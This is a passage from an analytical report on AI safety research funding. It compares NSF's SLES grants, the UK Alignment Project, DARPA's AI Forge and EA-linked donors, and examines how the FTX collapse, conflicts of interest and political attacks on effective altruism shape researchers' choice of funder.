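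Several poorly cited papers can hurt an assistant professor's case for tenure, which is one reason to recruit tenured faculty first. Changing fields may also reduce citations less for machine learning researchers than for control engineers, because someone who moves from computer vision to interpretability can publish at the same conferences and cite many of the same papers.

### Who won the SLES awards

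NSF's summaries of the first 11 projects don't include investigators' names. Two of the projects are about generative AI, five are mainly about robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems, and four are about general methods for safe learning. This sorting involves some judgment. For example, a University of Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) counts as general here, although its team's expertise included robotics.

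The investigators' backgrounds fit this pattern. In February 2025, NSF's grantees met with other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that most SLES investigators, across both rounds, came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Cyber-physical systems are computer-controlled machines and infrastructure, such as aircraft and power grids, and formal methods are ways of proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Researchers in all three fields were working on safety long before chatbots became a concern.

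University announcements identify the people behind five of the awards.

| Investigators | Department or laboratory | Subject of the award | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naira Hovakimyan and two colleagues | Mechanical science and engineering, Illinois | Safe learning in autonomous systems | First |
| Nikolai Matni and George Pappas | Robotics laboratory, Pennsylvania | Linking a system's design to what it learns in use | First |
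| Dinesh Jayaraman and three colleagues | Computer science and robotics, Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | First |
| Kyriakos Vamvoudakis | Aerospace engineering, Georgia Tech | Combining two kinds of learning with control theory | Probably second |
| Han Zhao and Tong Zhang | Computer science, Illinois | Detecting and reducing unsafe output from language models | Second |

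Three of the five awards show signs of building on earlier work. One of Hovakimyan's co-investigators had been a postdoc in her lab, according to Tucker's article for her department. Their project also adapts the "Simplex" design, a long-established idea in control engineering in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complicated one misbehaves. Vamvoudakis planned to use control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Zhao and Zhang planned to add their results to their department's existing course on trustworthy machine learning.

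None of the five awards clearly went to someone starting a new line of research. But five awards are a small part of the program, and university press offices choose which ones to publicize. The announcements also don't give enough information to classify anyone as a newcomer to AI safety or to rule out earlier money from an EA-linked funder. Doing so would require checking each lead investigator's publications and grant history.

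A full count could treat a lead investigator as a newcomer if she had no earlier paper or grant on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It could treat her project as close to her previous research if the resulting papers scored below a fixed level on the pivot measure. The result would depend heavily on which earlier papers counted as AI safety research. If a proof that a drone will not hit the ceiling counts, most of the grantees were already in the field and NSF recruited few people. If only work on systems that pursue unintended aims counts, many grantees had not worked in the field before, and some still have not, since their SLES projects deal with drones and cars.

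The grantees could not settle on a definition of safety either. According to their workshop report, the field has no concise one. Participants used the word for everything from keeping a car under the speed limit to avoiding catastrophic failures.

The funded work was what NSF had asked for, though Larks would probably see it as relabeling. Engineers who had spent years on safety guarantees were natural applicants. Some of their ideas may also transfer. For example, a trusted controller that takes over from an untrusted one resembles proposals in AI control, where a weaker but more trusted model monitors a stronger one.

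Still, the program does not seem to have attracted many researchers from core areas of machine learning. The workshop's organizers considered learning theory and large AI models critical to safety, and they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to add perspectives that most of the grantees lacked. The host's event page, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, listed broadening the scope of SLES as one of the meeting's aims. Attending a one-day meeting takes far less commitment than starting a new research program, so it is weak evidence that a professor plans to work on safety. Such a meeting may be a cheap way for an agency to introduce the subject to people who would not have applied for a grant.

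The workshop report recommends an AI safety research program to bring these communities together and argues that government should fund academic safety work because companies find safety hard to sell. Many participants would be well placed to win that money, so the recommendation is weak evidence that such a program would work.

The Illinois award is the best example of what supporters wanted. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Zhao and Zhang received $800,000, planned a new graduate course for fall 2025, and intended to ask NSF for more money when the grant ended. The course might introduce more people to the subject than the grant itself. Their plan to reapply shows that they wanted to continue, but SLES has closed, so they would need another program. Judging by Myers's figures, researchers who cannot find one will probably drift back toward their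 old subjects.

### The Alignment Project's search for theorists

The UK AI Security Institute invited proposals from more distant fields than NSF did, such as cryptography, economics and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. Few people in these fields had worked on alignment, so a grantee from one of them is more likely to be new to AI safety than a control engineer with a SLES award.

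The distance between a researcher's existing work and AI safety may be shorter than it looks. Complexity theorists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover to determine whether a claim is true. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves face a similar problem. A theorist who works on it changes her vocabulary and examples but keeps many of her methods. Myers's similarity score would overstate how far she has moved because it depends on the topics a document mentions.

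Apparently no one has published a count of how many of the first 60 projects went to people new to alignment. The same coding rule would give clearer results here than for SLES, because an economist's earlier papers are easier to tell apart from alignment research than a control engineer's. A count would still miss researchers whose applications were rejected, and it could overstate the fund's success if grantees wrote one alignment paper and then went back to their old subjects.

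The institute's advisory board included prominent theorists who were willing to be associated with the subject, such as Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs. But joining a board takes much less time than changing one's research, and the institute chose the board's members, so they cannot represent opinion in their fields.

Even if many grantees are newcomers, the government's name may have done little to attract them. The fund also offered cloud computing, help from specialist research sponsors, and a connection to the AI companies that paid for part of it. A theorist who has never trained a large model may value the sponsor's help most. The £5 million in computing credits, about £83,000 a project if shared equally, would matter a great deal to an experimental team but hardly at all to someone who writes proofs. An economist might have applied because few other funders would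 pay for their work.

In a future round, the institute could separate these motives by sending some researchers an invitation that stressed the government's role and others one that stressed computing power, expert help or the partner companies, with the same facts available to everyone on the website. If 4 percent of one group applied and 6 percent of another, the institute would need about 1,900 researchers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Some of these specialties might not have that many researchers, so it would have to combine several fields.

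### Universities and AI Forge

DARPA's first request for AI Forge went through senior university officers, such as vice presidents for research. In the University of Colorado's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the research office told professors on one campus that they could not reply to DARPA individually. They had until June 16, 2026, about two weeks after the program's announcement, to describe their achievements and facilities in up to 250 words each. The office did not promise to use what they sent.

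Universities were asked on the form for evidence of expertise in interpretability, control or adversarial robustness, such as funded projects and major publications. Two weeks is enough time to find professors who already do such work, or who can describe their work that way, but nobody changes a research program that quickly. An administrator could also have replied just to keep the university eligible for future funding.

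GovSignals's August list of 129 forum members included 12 of the 15 institutions that took part in the first 11 SLES projects, if the University of Nebraska System counts for its Lincoln campus. The other 117 members, including the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the University of Kansas Medical Center Research Institute, had no part in those projects. Princeton, which had led one of the projects, and Stanford were not on the list. Institutional interest is therefore much wider than the first round of SLES, although joining a forum requires little of a university and doesn't change what its professors study.

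The rules make it fairly easy for an established professor to take part without giving up her main subject. The project leader must give the project at least 20 percent of her time for a year, but the budget can pay to release her from teaching, and co-leaders have no minimum commitment. The program also provides cloud computing on top of the $1.5 million budget cap, which should appeal to people who study large models.

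The same rules limit how much the program can change a professor's research direction. Because a demonstration is due after 12 months, the safest choice is a professor who already knows the methods. A professor who won once could spend a fifth of her time on AI control for a year and then return to her earlier work. New calls should follow about every six months, however, and a professor who won repeatedly might move further into AI safety with each project.

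### How private funders recruited senior faculty

Private donors had recruited well-known AI researchers years earlier, some of them with small grants. The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants in 2015 averaged about $190,000, and the winners included the presidents of two leading AI associations. The average is far less than researchers would need to change subject, judging by Myers's figures. Most likely, people such as Thomas Dietterich were already interested in safety and could study it without changing their research much.

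Open Philanthropy directly approached the people it wanted. Stuart Russell's first grant for the Berkeley center came to about $1.1 million a year, close to the amount Myers found was needed for a small change of research direction, but Russell had already argued publicly for AI safety research. Yoshua Bengio's group was already well funded, so money alone can't explain his interest. In both cases, the foundation mostly helped a willing professor do more safety work.

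These donors chose leading AI researchers, whose students and colleagues would notice the funding. SLES reviewers could only rank the proposals they received. Hovakimyan's standing in control engineering, however high, would impress a machine learning department less than Bengio's would. On the available evidence, private funders did better at recruiting famous AI researchers, while NSF supported a larger group of engineers in neighboring fields.

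The comparison is unfair to NSF in one respect, because by 2023 private funders had been approaching the most willing senior researchers for eight years, and those who remained were probably harder to persuade. A public grant that won over even a few of them could have achieved more than the list of winners suggests. But if NSF's name had often persuaded such researchers, more machine learning researchers should have appeared among the SLES grantees.

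### Separating the public name from the money

Comparing SLES winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would measure the combined effect of NSF's name and its money. To separate the two, researchers would need a similar comparison for a private program. If the effects simply add together,

public winners − public near-misses = money + public name,

private winners − private near-misses = money + private name.

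Subtracting the second line from the first removes the effect of the money and leaves the difference between the effects of the two funders' names. This works only if the grants are of similar size and length, pay for similar research and attract similar applicants. NSF grants for research on cars and foundation grants for research on language models would not be comparable.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the SLES proposals and reviews, so they could have created a more direct test by offering some applicants who narrowly missed an NSF award private grants on the same terms. The public and private grantees would then have come from the same competition and had nearly equal scores. But the SLES awards carried the donors' names as well as NSF's, so the test would have compared private grants with partly private ones.

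The pivot measure would be a reasonable outcome for such a study, which would also need to check whether each person's papers had moved toward AI safety or just away from their old subject. The main problem is the small sample. Suppose there were 20 winners and 20 near-misses, and that pivots varied among similar researchers with a standard deviation of 0.25, an invented figure. The study would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 or more. Hill and colleagues found a gap of that size in 2020 between the typical paper on COVID-19 and the typical paper on anything else. For the study to have that chance of detecting an effect, SLES would therefore have had to redirect its winners about as much as the pandemic redirected the scientists who worked on it. Detecting a difference between the effects of two funders' names would take even more people.

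Comparing winners with near-misses would also miss the call's influence on people who didn't receive a grant. Dori-Hacohen had expected most of the benefit to come from such people. A professor who spent two months on a SLES proposal and lost may have kept working on the idea, which would make the award look less effective even though the program did more good. To detect this influence, researchers could compare specific topics that the SLES call named, such as monitoring a system for unsafe behavior, with similar topics that it left out. If papers by established faculty grew faster on the named topics after February 2023, the call probably had some influence. For language models, however, the release of ChatGPT three months earlier would make this comparison hard to trust.

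## Whether the reputation of effective altruism has changed researchers' choice of funder

Some professors who would like to study AI safety may not want an EA-linked funder's name on their CVs, even if its grants are larger or arrive sooner than public ones. If there are many such professors, a government program could bring them into the field without special prestige, simply because its funding isn't linked to EA.

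A researcher might turn down EA-linked money because she dislikes the movement or expects her colleagues to think less of her for taking it. She may see a conflict of interest, for example because the funder owns shares in a company whose models she studies. She may fear that the payments will stop or that a court will make her return them. She may also fear an attack by politicians who oppose EA.

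Strictly speaking, only dislike of the movement is stigma. A researcher who admires EA could still worry about conflicts of interest or a donor's bankruptcy, and she usually doesn't need the professional respect of the politicians who might attack her. A government grant doesn't solve all of these problems, and some private grants solve them just as well.

| Reason to avoid the funder | What would remove it | Would a government grant help? |
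|---|---|---|
| Dislike of EA | Any funder outside the movement | Yes, but so would a grant from Schmidt Sciences |
| Conflict of interest | A funder with no stake in the findings | Usually, unless AI companies help pay for the program |
| Fear of losing the money | Full payment in advance from a solvent donor | Partly, since NSF has ended grants early |
| Fear of political attack | Money that politicians neither control nor notice | It depends on who is in power |

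### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of EA's most visible donors through his FTX wealth. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. She calculated from the fund's announcements that university-linked projects received more than $13 million. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Princeton and Cambridge, had grants of more than $100,000 each. These totals include many subjects besides AI safety.

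FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't, and he left on February 1.

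People who had already received grants had to worry about repaying them. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action, though it did not mention the Future Fund specifically. One American recipient of more than $150,000 was trying to give the money back. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many of them to wait.

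Unreliable funding is a bigger problem for a student than for an established professor. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a funder pays a four-year grant in annual installments and has a 10 percent chance of collapsing between one payment and the next. The student can expect to receive, on average,

(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ÷ 4 ≈ 86 percent

of the money. But her chance of receiving all four payments is only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and three-quarters of the funding may not produce a degree. A professor with several grants could make up the missing year from another one. Junior researchers therefore have good reason to prefer a more stable funder, whatever they think of EA. NSF's terminations in 2025 showed that public money can stop early too, but they mainly cost researchers future payments. Some FTX grantees also had to worry about money they had already spent.

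The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had returned its $1.25 million FTX grant, less some expenses, to FTX's bankruptcy estate by 2024. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The decision was easier because ARC had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace it.

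In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of $1.25 million over two years, the same size as the FTX grant ARC was giving up. Neither organization described it as a replacement. But ARC was evidently still willing to take money from an EA-linked funder, so its objection was to the source of FTX's wealth.

The clearest refusal came from Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. The Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million, but Our World in Data's trustees rejected the offer after due diligence and other checks, founder Max Roser told Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. It is unclear whether they decided before or after FTX collapsed. Our World in Data had applied for the money, so its staff presumably had no strong objection to EA funders in general.

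### The objection to EA money

FTX's collapse strengthened an older case against EA funding. Timnit Gebru, one of the movement's best-known critics, co-led Google's AI ethics team and later founded her own research institute. She argues that a few very rich donors have drawn attention and talent toward an imagined superintelligence and away from people AI already harms, such as targets of biased software and badly paid workers who label training data. She also objects that EA money helped build the companies whose products the movement warns about. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), an explainer in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that EA donors helped finance Anthropic's beginnings and supported research at OpenAI.

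Critics also object that the movement's funders and grantees are too close. The Future Fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic adviser. Kahn found that Longview listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as an adviser, along with another of the fund's leaders, the philosopher and EA co-founder William MacAskill. Together these grants equal about 18 percent of the $160 million the fund said it had awarded by September 2022. Skeptics have no way to know whether an independent panel would also have approved them.

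MacAskill replied that anyone who committed fraud at FTX had abandoned EA's principles, and that the movement should reject the idea that good ends justify bad means. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was more critical of the movement, writing that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behavior or given him a convenient rationalization for it. Neither man's remarks address Gebru's complaint about whose priorities set the research agenda, which would apply even if every donor were honest.

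Defenders have a better answer to her complaint about priorities. At an EA conference in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes argued that nobody would take the dangers of AI very seriously without the movement's pioneers, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He exaggerates, but donors did pay for work on the subject when few others would, and many machine learning researchers now share the concern.

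Part of the disagreement is about what donors and researchers would have done otherwise. A donor who gives because he fears extinction would probably not have funded research on biased hiring software instead, so the research that critics prefer may have lost little money. The loss of talent could be larger, because a doctoral student can write only one dissertation. Counting the students who chose alignment over AI ethics, and the funding available to them in each field, would help show how large that loss was.

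Gebru's objection to the research agenda would also apply to some public grants, such as those from the Alignment Project, which pay for much the same research that EA donors support. A professor who thinks alignment is a distraction will not change her mind because a government institute chose the grantees. Public funding therefore helps only with colleagues who accept the subject but object to EA donors.

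Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, is closer to that position. He served on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, and later worked at the US AI Safety Institute. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Reich (2025) described the movement's early talk of existential risk as "not especially politically savvy" and complained of its overconfidence. He contrasted jobs at startups with work in the "distinctively authoritative and legitimate institutions of democratic government". But as places where AI researchers gain their reputations, he pointed to professional bodies such as NeurIPS, and he advised his listeners to seek election to their boards.

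### Suspicion in Washington

EA's reputation can also affect government programs that deal with people close to the movement. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to the director of NIST about the AI Safety Institute the agency was setting up. They were three Democrats and three Republicans, according to a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They wanted details of how NIST would fund and oversee the work, and Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they were concerned about grants to outside organizations.

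The lawmakers' reported complaints were about the quality of AI safety research and the lack of open competition. Journalists connected the dispute to EA because the proposed partner, RAND, had ties to the movement. A skeptical academic could share the lawmakers' concerns without having any opinion of EA.

VentureBeat reported in *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* that staff members and scientists threatened to resign when NIST prepared to hire Christiano, ARC's founder, because they feared that his association with EA would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. In the EA Forum thread *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one commenter doubted that the sources worked at NIST, while another thought that a threat to resign was concrete enough to take seriously.

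Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that a presidential order had assigned to the institute, such as assessing chemical and biological risks. Kaushik also told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension about being asked to measure hypothetical dangers. The institute hired Christiano in April 2024 to lead the design of its model tests. If the report is accurate, EA's reputation made the appointment more contentious but did not prevent it. Christiano had helped invent a widely used method of training language models, a technical credential that a newer researcher would lack.

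Reich also described how people in the AI safety community adapted to their audience in Washington. They began to talk about catastrophic risk instead of existential risk, and they demonstrated to national security officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. He thought this worked. They could make the subject more acceptable by describing it differently, without changing who paid for the research.

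### The attacks of 2026

Opposition to EA became much louder after the Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed. In September 2026, a memo circulating in the White House described the movement as alarmist, globalist and cult-like, according to ABC Color, which cites the news site Axios. Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans that contrasted EA with Americanism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that EA-linked organizations belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation, AFP reports. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, accused the movement of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

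Some of the attacks traced grants. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that Sacks had shared its investigation with his followers. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the partisan student newspaper The Stanford Review, used looser connections, including old jobs, political donations and EA Forum accounts. Turning down a grant therefore gives a researcher only limited protection, because critics can still point to a conference she attended or a former colleague.

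The attacks could still influence where American academics apply. AI Forge is run by DARPA, which is part of the Defense Department, whose accounts mocked EA. A professor who hopes to win an AI Forge grant may not want Coefficient Giving on her CV, especially if political appointees begin to review awards, as the White House budget office has proposed. It is unknown whether an official would hold an earlier grant against her.

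If a researcher worried about politicians takes public money instead of a Coefficient Giving grant, those politicians gain more direct control over her funding. They can criticize Coefficient Giving, but they can't cancel its grants the way NSF canceled grants for misinformation research. A researcher who fears only bad publicity might move to a public funder, while one who fears losing her budget might move to a private one.

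Some people have responded by distancing themselves from the label. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer published in Hong Kong, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of EA, although his personal and professional circle has close ties to it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged several difficult years after FTX but told AFP that the movement was now "on an up", citing attendance at the October conference. They could both be right about their own circles, since a movement can attract more members while executives and professors become less willing to identify with it.

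### Conflicts of interest at ARC and METR

Some people in the EA community have claimed that ARC and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. METR, which grew out of ARC, has a strong reason to worry about such conflicts because it assesses AI companies' claims about the safety of their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR and is married to the president of Anthropic, as METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses. He now works at Anthropic too. If METR had relied on Open Philanthropy's money while testing Anthropic's models, its funder's co-founder would have had a close family interest in the results.

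The claim is too broad in ARC's case. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a $265,000 grant as well as the $1.25 million from November 2022, so ARC accepted about $1.5 million in 2022. It may have avoided the foundation's money at other times.

It is plausible but unproven that effective altruism's reputation has changed METR's choice of funders. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's chief executive, Barnes, wrote that its emphasis on independence shapes its "funding options" and that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for its tests. She did not mention avoiding Open Philanthropy. METR's current list of supporters does not name Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others".

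The same list suggests that METR isn't trying to avoid association with EA. It openly thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, the philanthropic adviser that had received $15 million from the Future Fund. Meanwhile, METR has become stricter about money connected to AI companies. Barnes had been willing to accept donations from individual employees within limits, but METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. These choices are consistent with worry about conflicts of interest and little concern about stigma.

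METR found money outside effective altruism. In 2024 it won support from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). It has since added the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, a government body, is one of many supporters on METR's list, and most of the well-known ones are private. An organization that wants more respectable funders can evidently find some among ordinary foundations, although few university laboratories are as famous as METR.

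In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's money had reached METR and compromised its assessments of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that Bass's post had nearly 5 million views but did not check whether his claim was true. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, replied that his organization had not received Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Moskovitz said that his foundation held all of them and that he did not benefit personally.

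Even on Moskovitz's account, a conflict remains for some researchers. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. A stake of that size would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If Anthropic does well, the foundation has more to give away. A professor who studies the flaws in Anthropic's models could reasonably prefer not to take money that comes from Moskovitz, even if she admires everything else about EA. An NSF grant would avoid this conflict, but an Alignment Project grant might not, because Anthropic contributes to that fund.

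Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and argues that these ties provide useful knowledge as well as creating conflicts. The same is true of NSF's reviewers, since experts usually know one another. But NSF has an advantage because its reviewers can return to their own jobs, whereas a foundation's staff continue to choose grants in the same small field.

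### Who still takes the money

Large AI safety organizations continue to accept EA-linked money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a few weeks after the White House memo, up from $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI. MATS, which trains people who want to become AI safety researchers, received $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving in two payments in 2025, according to its *Financial Transparency*, so many newcomers to the field begin their careers with this funder's help.

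These two organizations are weak evidence of what professors would do, because they already work mainly with people who accept the subject and would struggle to replace such large sums. A professor still has her salary and can apply to NSF's ordinary programs.

It is almost impossible for outsiders to see a researcher refuse EA funding, because a researcher who dislikes EA can simply not apply, which leaves no record. Even when a well-known researcher has no grant from Open Philanthropy, it is hard to tell why. Some members of the EA community complain that Open Philanthropy avoided controversial people to protect its reputation, so the funder may have avoided the researcher.

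Many researchers who accept EA-linked money may prefer not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 safety researchers would prefer to avoid it, but only 10 of them can find another funder. Someone looking only at their grants would count 10 of those 30. If a public program then funded the other 20, that observer might conclude that EA's reputation had worsened, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

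The evidence so far consists of individual decisions, mostly by nonprofits. It does not show how many researchers have switched from private to public funders, or whether EA's reputation caused any of those switches. Grant records could show who had Open Philanthropy money before 2023 and an NSF safety grant afterwards, but not why, and some of these people would have wanted both.

A survey could separate professors' reasons for refusing a Coefficient Giving grant by varying the terms of a hypothetical offer. If far more professors accepted when the grant was paid in full in advance, fear of losing the money would explain part of their reluctance. If more accepted when told that the foundation had no investments in AI companies, concern about conflicts of interest would explain another part. If those who still refused would take the same grant from a private foundation outside EA, that would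 suggest they objected to the movement itself.

### The new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives reasons for the change other than escaping EA's reputation. The organization had begun to work with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and people often confused it with better-known organizations. Its staff also felt that "Open" no longer described it well, because it published less about its reasoning than it had in its early years.

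In *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, a thread on the EA Forum, an apparent staff member commented that some journalists thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI and some potential grantees thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Soros, a financier, is a frequent target of American conservatives, so the second mistake could have hurt Open Philanthropy politically. The organization did not mention this risk or EA's reputation.

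The name change would have been a weak way to hide a connection with EA. The old name did not contain "effective altruism", and the organization points out that the new one contains "efficient", a reference to its emphasis on cost-effectiveness. Critics easily found the connection in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's decline in openness matters more for academic standing than its name does. It now publishes fewer of its deliberations and features selected grants separately for each fund instead of listing grants in one central database. These changes may save its staff a lot of work, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge the value of its grants as a credential.

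### Refusing military money

Academics have also refused money from public funders. In the mid-1980s, thousands of American scientists and engineers pledged not to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. They doubted that the program could protect the population, and they argued that researchers who joined it would lend it their universities' prestige and help it win support in Congress. This is the reverse of what supporters of government safety grants expect, which is that a respected agency will make a doubtful subject respectable. A critic of EA could likewise refuse its money to avoid making it more respectable.

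Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan and a pacifist, has refused military funding for much of his career while accepting NSF grants. Like the people who signed the pledge, he objected to a particular use of public money rather than to government funding in general.

This distinction matters more now that DARPA leads the main American program for AI safety research. American machine learning researchers expressed little trust in the military in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They might still accept its grants, since many American computer scientists have built careers on defense money. But some who are uncomfortable with EA may be even less comfortable with the Pentagon. When SLES was open, they could apply to a civilian agency for a grant specifically for AI safety, although Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the program. Those who want to avoid both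 EA and military money now have to compete in NSF's general programs or look for a private donor outside EA.
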